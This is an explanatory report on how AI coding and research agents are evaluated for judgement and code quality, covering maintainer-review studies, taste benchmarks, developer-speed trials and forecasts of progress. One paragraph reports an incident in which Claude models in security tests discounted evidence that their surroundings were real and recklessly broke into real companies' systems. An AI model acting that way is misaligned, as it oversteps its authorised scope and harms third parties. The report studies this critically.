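def find_member(email):
    if not email:
        return None
    cleaned = email.strip().lower()
    for address, member in members.items():
        if address.strip().lower() == cleaned:
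            return member
    return None
```

Both patches pass the project's tests, which log in a member with capitals in the address and check that an unknown address fails. A maintainer would probably merge the short patch and refuse the long one. The long patch reimplements `normalise_email`. Its check for an empty address is unnecessary, because no member has one and the search would find no match anyway. It also goes through the whole membership list at every login, whereas the old code looked the address up directly. Nobody would notice the slowdown with the four members in the test data, but they might with 200,000.

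The most serious objection is that a later change to the library could break login. If `normalise_email` is extended to drop dots, because some mail providers ignore them, the login page would still apply the old rule, so new members with a dot in their address could sign up but not log in.

Even the short patch might not be enough. If the password-reset page contains the same faulty lookup, a maintainer could reasonably expect the contributor to find and fix it too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) calls this quality thoroughness. It conflicts with keeping the patch small, and the contributor can't tell from the bug report which matters more. If a colleague is already rewriting the reset page, the extra fix would only interfere with that work.

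Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a real pair of patches, though the task was a clean-up and not a bug fix. A C++ project wanted all its warnings to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted a single call:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line only and wrote the rest straight to the error stream:

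```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Users see the same text either way, but if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING` to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The maintainer had made this point a condition of merging, so the patch failed. A human newcomer could easily make the same mistake, and one review comment would fix it.

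### What maintainers made of passing patches

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming agents, grades them using automatic tests alone. Its 500 problems come from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project as it stood before the fix. Its patch must make the tests that failed because of the bug pass, without breaking any that passed before.

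Tests of this kind can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that contributors write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems screened by people, in August 2024. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, mainly because the problems had leaked into training data, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

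In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of what maintainers think of patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell them where a patch came from, although AI-written code has typical features that may reveal its origin.

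METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had to work without the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing or poor tests in the patches, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. Overlooking the tests favoured the models. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks of the program's behaviour or none.

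Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. To estimate this noise, METR mixed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before in with the models' patches. The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model passes the automatic tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would accept its patch on 25%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 25% divided by 0.68, or about 37%, and the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 23.

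The actual figures were close to this example. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The result hardly changed when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

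METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would refuse. This could have made the models look worse than they were, but a check on 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than the acceptance rates because most of the benchmark's issues take people a similar amount of time.

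### Reasons for rejection

Reviewers could refuse a patch for one of three reasons: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. In the first two cases, the code was wrong and the tests missed the error. Part of the 24-point gap therefore comes from weak tests rather than poor taste.

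METR found that the mix of reasons changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed maintainer review much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.
- Claude 4 Opus had almost the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many issues on which the older model had failed the tests now failed only on code quality.
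- Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was considerably weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models.

The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus shows how an acceptance rate can hide progress. A patch that needs tidying is much closer to being useful than one that doesn't work, but both count as rejected. Once a model's code works, poor quality becomes the main reason to reject it, so more complaints about quality can be a sign of improvement.

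### Whether acceptance is rising more slowly

The automatic score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. If this difference were real, automatic scores would overstate progress more each year. METR considers the evidence weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the trends are based on only five models. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

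The results also differed between the three projects. Acceptance rose 21 points a year more slowly than the automatic score in Sphinx and 24 points more slowly in pytest, but 12 points a year faster in scikit-learn. The finding also depends on how one treats the human baseline, since without the adjustment for noisy reviewers, the overall difference in growth would be 15.5 points and statistically significant. The size of the gap between acceptance and the automatic score is much more certain, since the gap appeared in all three projects.

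### What the study did not claim

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback. Most human contributors revise their patches after a maintainer comments, and the 47 human patches in the baseline had already been accepted once. METR therefore did not present its result as a comparison of AI and people under equal conditions. It also did not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. It thought that better elicitation (the prompting, tools and feedback used to bring out what a model can do) could probably solve many of the remaining quality problems.

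The study covered only one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The issues were old, and reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model it tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in 2025.

In an earlier study, from 2025, METR compared test results with its own staff's reviews of one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable. Small patches leave less room for poor design, so the later study might well have found a wider gap between test results and human review if its tasks had been larger.

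### Models from 2026

The closest tests of newer models replace live reviewers with criteria that maintainers write in advance. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Meeting the others earns partial credit.

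Several of the checks address taste directly. One runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the bug. Another limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may add. A separate language model assesses design and readability by comparing the patch with the maintainer's written criterion.

Cognition deliberately keeps its task instructions short. It contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench, another programming benchmark. The instructions for that task specify which functions to leave out, how to compare labels and how large a speed-up is required (5,000 times). That task resembles a contest problem because the agent has little to infer about what the user wants.

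In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version. Cognition had also released a harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, which requires larger changes and has 43% more blocking criteria. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%.

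A patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the 45.5% score is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score and may be a good deal higher. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products. Even so, the maintainers' criteria are more specific than METR's accept-or-refuse decisions, and the newest models were still failing many of them.

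Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* separates working code from tasteful code more clearly. It has 100 tasks from 12 projects, with requests worded roughly as an engineer would receive them. The basic solve rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's code behaves correctly. The tasteful solve rate is the share on which the code also satisfies the task's design preferences and a taste judge. According to Snorkel AI, the judge compares the patch with the existing codebase and a reference solution, and checks whether the patch is minimal, well conceived, clean, fluent and well made.

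The July results come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), and the autumn results come from Snorkel AI's later leaderboard. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

| Model | Results from | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful ÷ basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |
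| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

In July, GPT-5.5 produced working code more often than any other model in the table and tasteful code least often. Even among models of the same generation, then, the one that passes tests most often can write acceptable code least often. GPT-6 Astra's basic rate was only about 3 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but its tasteful rate was more than twice as high. For the larger Claude models, the share of working solutions that counted as tasteful stayed at roughly three fifths, so their tasteful rate rose mainly because more of their code worked.

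Comparisons between July and autumn scores are approximate. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.1% in July and 34.7% on a later leaderboard, so the scoring or the settings must have changed. A shift of that size would not explain the 21-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Even with Claude Opus 5.5, more than a third of the working solutions did not count as tasteful. Some of these, like some in METR's study, may have been rejected because the agent lacked project knowledge that nobody had written down for it, rather than because it lacked judgement.

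### After the merge

Researchers can also track what happens to real pull requests after maintainers merge them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. The difference is small in absolute terms, at under 2 in every 100 merges, but the figure excludes pull requests that maintainers refused.

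Maintainers can also merge code that doesn't do what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged patches that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 28 that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code. Acceptance by a maintainer is therefore also an imperfect measure, particularly for qualities such as speed that a reader cannot see in the code.

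Agents sometimes change only what they need to. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 3,781 of 6,724 patches that solved their task changed a single unit of code. This is consistent with METR's small issues, where the human fix was usually short too. Good design is harder to maintain in larger jobs and over a series of jobs on the same code.

### Extending the same code repeatedly

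A single patch reveals little about foresight, since nobody has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents extend their own earlier code. It contains 36 problems with 3 to 8 stages each, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation.

One problem is to build a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it at stages two and five, while an agent that puts everything specific to a language behind one interface can add new languages there. The specifications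 cover only inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the design itself, and it never sees the tests.

To measure decay, Orlanski and colleagues calculate two numbers from the code. Structural erosion is the extent to which complexity piles up in a few tangled functions. For a function $f$, let $\mathrm{CC}(f)$ be its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of branching points plus one, and $\mathrm{SLOC}(f)$ its number of lines of source code. Its mass is

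$$\operatorname{mass}(f)=\mathrm{CC}(f)\sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)},$$

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10:

$$\text{Erosion}=\frac{\sum_{f:\,\mathrm{CC}(f)>10}\operatorname{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \operatorname{mass}(f)}.$$

For example, if a program has one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines, and two of complexity 3 and 16 lines each, the masses are 72, 12 and 12, so erosion is 72/96, or 0.75. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as building a list by hand where a built-in function would do.

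Both measures are crude stand-ins for taste. Splitting the large function into two of complexity 6 would reduce erosion to zero, even if the split made no sense. But they do not depend on anyone's opinion, and researchers can calculate them at every stage.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is strict because each stage repeats the tests from all earlier stages, so an early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when counting only the tests for the current stage, and 66.8% on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. Across all the models, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Later stages may be harder, so the fall does not by itself prove that poor design caused the failures.

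The code got worse by both measures, with erosion rising in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, where most programmers would have written one helper function.

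In an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski observed that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many layers of abstraction. Advice to write less or to reuse more code would therefore suit one model better than the other.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at 13,667 points in their history. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code, and only 18 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, so some decay is normal, but it rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code.

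The difference in levels is more convincing than the difference in speed, because the steps being compared are not the same size. A stage in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a young program, whereas a commit (a saved set of changes) in an established project may alter only a few lines.

These results came from a prompt that told the agent little more than to solve the problem. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan before any code. GPT-5.5 responded strongly:

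| Prompt | All tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Avoid listed bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and only slightly more verbose. This supports METR's view that prompting can remove many quality problems. However, the model passed all the tests at about 11 fewer of the 196 stages. Code written with this prompt also started out better but usually still got worse from stage to stage. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. A prompt can evidently suppress habits the model can recognise, but it does less to help the model choose a structure that will suit later requests.

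Taste also seems to involve partly separate skills, such as writing a tidy program from scratch and fitting a change into someone else's project. GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion and verbosity of the 15 models under the basic prompt, yet in July it had the lowest tasteful solve rate in the Senior SWE-Bench results.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) tests agents on a series of changes to existing projects. In one case, an agent had to stop a program from processing streams (data that arrives bit by bit). The program passed each value along a chain of components until one accepted it. The agent made the last component refuse streams, which was reasonable in isolation, but then no component accepted them and three previously passing tests failed. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates in this benchmark fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own code.

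None of these figures on decay covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. The newest model on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard is still GPT-5.5.

### Trials of developers' speed

If working code still needs a lot of cleaning up, developers might save little time by using AI. METR tested whether AI saved time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that the developers nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up.

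METR later said that its maintainer study makes this slowdown slightly less surprising. But the trial did not establish what caused the slowdown, and the tools it tested are now well out of date. Its more lasting lesson is that self-reports can be unreliable, since participants reported a speedup when they had actually slowed down.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

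METR does not trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer said the tasks they held back would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than it estimated. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have made recruitment harder.

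The developers who stayed in the trial caused further problems. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

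Time is also an incomplete measure of AI's benefit. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they used AI, so a maintainer might rate the code from a faster task differently. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which each developer works either always or never with AI. The always-or-never design would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruiting people for the group without AI even harder.

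## Judgement in research and other work without quick feedback

A maintainer can often tell within a day whether a patch is acceptable, but a research team may spend six months on a question and learn only at the end, or years later, that another question would have been a better use of the time. The team may never find out, because nobody worked on the other question. Much of a researcher's skill is therefore research taste, which means picking problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

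### Measuring judgement without an answer key

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which mixture of training data works best. It could train forty small models, one for each candidate mixture, or train only four, choosing the mixtures for the last two after seeing the results of the first two. To test whether a language model can pick the better plan, an evaluator can compare its choice with experts' choices, measure what each plan costs, or wait to see how the research turns out.

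Asking experts is quick, and it works for anything on which experts have opinions. However, experts disagree, and a model that is right where they are wrong loses marks. Some algebra shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose one plan really is better and each expert picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

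$$a=q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

If experts agree 77% of the time, $q$ is about 0.87. A model that picks the better plan with probability $p$ will match an expert's choice with probability

$$m=pq+(1-p)(1-q),$$

so even a perfect model would score only 87%. In practice experts read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so they make some of the same mistakes. Their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are.

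Judgement can be measured without relying on opinions by counting the money or computation it saves. If the usual approach needs 10,000 processor-hours to reach a certain result and the model's plan needs 2,500, the model's choices have saved 75% of the computation. But the evaluator has to fix the goal in advance, so this measure cannot detect a model that efficiently answers questions not worth asking.

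Later outcomes, such as whether a project worked or whether other researchers built on it, are closest to what people care about, but they take a long time to observe and depend heavily on luck. If 30% of the projects chosen by someone with good taste succeeded, against 20% of those chosen by someone with poor taste, an evaluator would need about 290 finished projects from each person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then, developers would have replaced the model under test several times. Citations arrive sooner, but they partly measure what is fashionable.

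### Long tasks and open-ended tasks

METR bases its time horizons (the task lengths at which models succeed half the time) mostly on tasks that a program can score. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t)=h_0\,2^{t/d}.$$

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time on METR's task suites at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, had put it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023.

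The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite meant to last eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that uncertainty of this kind could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error depended on difficulty. For example, if METR had hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more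 data from METR.

The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Accounts of this result differ, so it is safer to conclude only that the models did poorly.

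Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because a plausible design can fail in many ways. The instructions may be ambiguous, the scoring program may contain a mistake, or a model may be able to score points without doing the work. METR's own staff run into these problems. When they revised their suite of 170 tasks in January, they removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally for one of these reasons. The models' poor results would therefore be more informative if compared with the share of human designs that METR's researchers find useful, which may also be low.

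In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark made by the non-profit Redwood Research. It contains over a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety (Todd, 2026, *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*). Experts score each argument, and evaluators check how closely a model's scores match the experts'. METR (2026) had already used LMCA in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. The benchmark measures how well a model can assess an argument that someone else has written, a skill that is useful in research but easier than thinking of a good argument.

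In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such mistakes can make a report useless even if every later step is correct. METR described the problem in one sentence and did not say how often it occurred, so this is an observation about one model on one task.

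Misjudging which information matters can also do harm outside a research report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined security tests in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. The testers' statement gave the models a reason for their belief, but a careful person would have stopped to ask on much weaker evidence, because continuing by mistake meant breaking into someone's computers and stopping would have wasted only an afternoon.

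Later models have improved most clearly where a score is available. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

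### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE*, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, tests a narrower skill, which is the ability to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and worked backwards to the question that each might have answered. They added some questions of their own, then had Claude Opus 4.6 write new proposals in response, and these are the proposals used in the test.

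For each question, four experienced safety researchers then individually scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. They next split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about substance, such as whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Baig and colleagues raised this figure by being selective about which preferences to keep:

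| Preferences kept | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, with "strong" confidence | 68% |
| As above, with scores at least 2 points apart | 77% |

They also allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times, and were left with 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other discussion pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's conversation, so the rise in agreement does not come simply from colleagues persuading each other.

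The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The 77% estimate for people depends somewhat on the method. Baig and colleagues drew one researcher's score for each proposal at random, so the two scores in a comparison could come from different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker. Agreement rose to 83% when they used only comparisons in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had such a comparison.

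Disagreement among the experts also makes the gap between people and models look smaller than it is. If experts err independently, as the formulas above assume, 77% agreement implies that an expert picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model that matches the experts on 60% of pairs picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. The gap is then 23 percentage points instead of 17.

Because there are so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing, including Claude Fable 5, though only just. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents. The benchmark can therefore support the claim that models are worse than experts at this task, but not a ranking of the models.

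On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time, or on about 51 pairs. If these are among the 92, the overall average implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. A model that guessed would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for.

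For example, suppose the question is how to tell when a model is lying about its reasons. One proposal offers a detector for this, but trains it on statements that researchers have ordered the model to falsify, which may be nothing like the lies that matter. The other studies only whether models can predict their own answers, which leaves most of the question open but would produce a solid result. An experienced researcher might well prefer the second, while a model that checks each proposal against the question will prefer the first. The model's habit is sensible for a student in an exam, where the question is always worth answering. Its choice also suggests that some of the failure comes from how it understands the request, so a prompt that told it to ignore the original question might help.

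TASTE includes only clear cases, so it leaves out the close calls, where experts are unsure and good taste may matter most. No one knows, either, which of the proposals would have led to good research. A model with unusual but correct views about AI safety would score badly.

### Experiment design and everyday research

TastEval measures research taste without relying on anyone's opinion. The model receives a goal, such as adapting a language model to a specific task, and must design experiments that will show how to reach it. A model with better taste designs more informative experiments, so it needs less computation to reach the same performance. According to Todd, models' results on TastEval began to improve faster around the start of 2026.

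Despite their similar names, TASTE and TastEval test largely different abilities. In TASTE the model has to decide what is worth finding out, while in TastEval someone has already decided that. A model that scores well on TastEval would probably choose the four training runs over the forty, but it might not have noticed that the data mixture was the wrong thing to study.

Records from a working laboratory avoid the artificiality of both tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing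 inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The amount of unfamiliar context in these two tasks may matter more than whether the result can be checked. The two figures do not fit the idea that models are good at whatever a program can check and bad at the rest. Inference code is fairly easy to check, because it either gives the right output at the required speed or it doesn't, but it has to fit into a large existing system where a mistake in one part can slow down everything else. Monitoring a training run takes some judgement, since someone has to decide whether an unusual change in a graph is worth waking a colleague for. However, the work consists of many small, familiar decisions.

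The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout the period. If routine tasks made up about a fifth of the total in March and half in October, the overall success rate would roughly double without any improvement in the agents. It is at least as likely that researchers give harder work to agents as they come to trust them more, in which case the success rate understates the improvement. METR's second trial of developers' speed had a similar problem because participants held some tasks back.

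OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily despite the agents' low reliability. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if people can quickly see that it has failed, which is easier with a crashed program than with a badly chosen experiment.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam estimates how long a task can be before agents' success rate drops below 80%. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratio was 33.

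If an agent can do nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks but is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 12 minutes, its success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Other things about a task must therefore matter a great deal. Naam considers the objection that some tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's ratio for the 80% threshold is sensitive to such details and relies on converting a general index of benchmark results into hours of work. The direction of the gap is more believable than its size, since METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and much real work has neither.

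### Whether a lower level means slower progress

Nearly all these results put models below experts. Some observers conclude that AI will become superhuman in a few narrow fields, while work that needs taste or strategy limits progress everywhere else. Todd objects that they mistake weaker performance for slow improvement. Todd thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

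The distinction is easy to state in terms of time horizons. Let $h_A(t)$ be the length of programming tasks that models can do and $h_B(t)$ the length of tasks that need judgement. If judgement is $L$ months behind but both horizons double every $d$ months, then

$$h_B(t)=h_A(t-L),\qquad \frac{h_A(t)}{h_B(t)}=2^{L/d}.$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a delay of two years produces a ratio of about 100. Models that could do 100-hour programming tasks would manage only one-hour tasks that need judgement, which looks like a fundamental weakness, and yet two years later they would manage the 100-hour ones. If the judgement horizon doubled only every 7.2 months, the delay would grow by six months every year. A single test on a single date cannot tell these cases apart. The test has to be repeated as new models come out, and only some of the evidence meets that condition:

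| Measure | Level in 2026 | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA, scoring arguments | Below experts | Steady rise over three years |
| TASTE, choosing proposals | 60%, against 77% for experts | No clear trend |
| TastEval, designing experiments | Not compared with experts here | Faster since about the start of 2026 |
| Harvey LAB, legal work | About 16% of tasks | None in March 2026 |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 23% in March 2026 |
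| METR, designing evaluations | Few or none useful | One date only |

LMCA is Todd's best evidence. No program can check whether a philosophical argument is good, yet models have steadily become better at matching experts' scores. This refutes the claim that AI is improving only at verifiable tasks. Based on the trend since 2023, Todd expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028. That would be about two years after models overtook the best human contestants in programming in 2025 and 2026, which is a plausible delay for this skill. Todd says another Redwood test, in which models comment on AI alignment research notes, shows similar results.

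The evidence on research design supports Todd's case less than it seems to. TastEval is a verifiable task by Todd's definition, because a program can measure how much computation a set of experiments used and how well the resulting model performs. Someone who believed that models improve quickly only at verifiable tasks would expect rapid progress on it.

For law, Todd cites Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. This is a real gain in eight months on work that used to be considered a matter of expert judgement, but its size is uncertain. Todd's two figures link to separate leaderboards, one of them labelled as version 1, so the tasks or the scoring may have changed in between. We also can't calculate a meaningful doubling time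 from a score that starts at zero, and the models may have been improving for a year before they completed their first task.

Todd's figures on what people buy are weaker evidence of judgement. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, but law firms may be buying it for searches and routine drafting. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and these bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. On average, such a book therefore earns a little under half as much as other books. Their share of revenue has again grown fast from a low level, but cheap production would explain much of that growth even if the writing had not improved.

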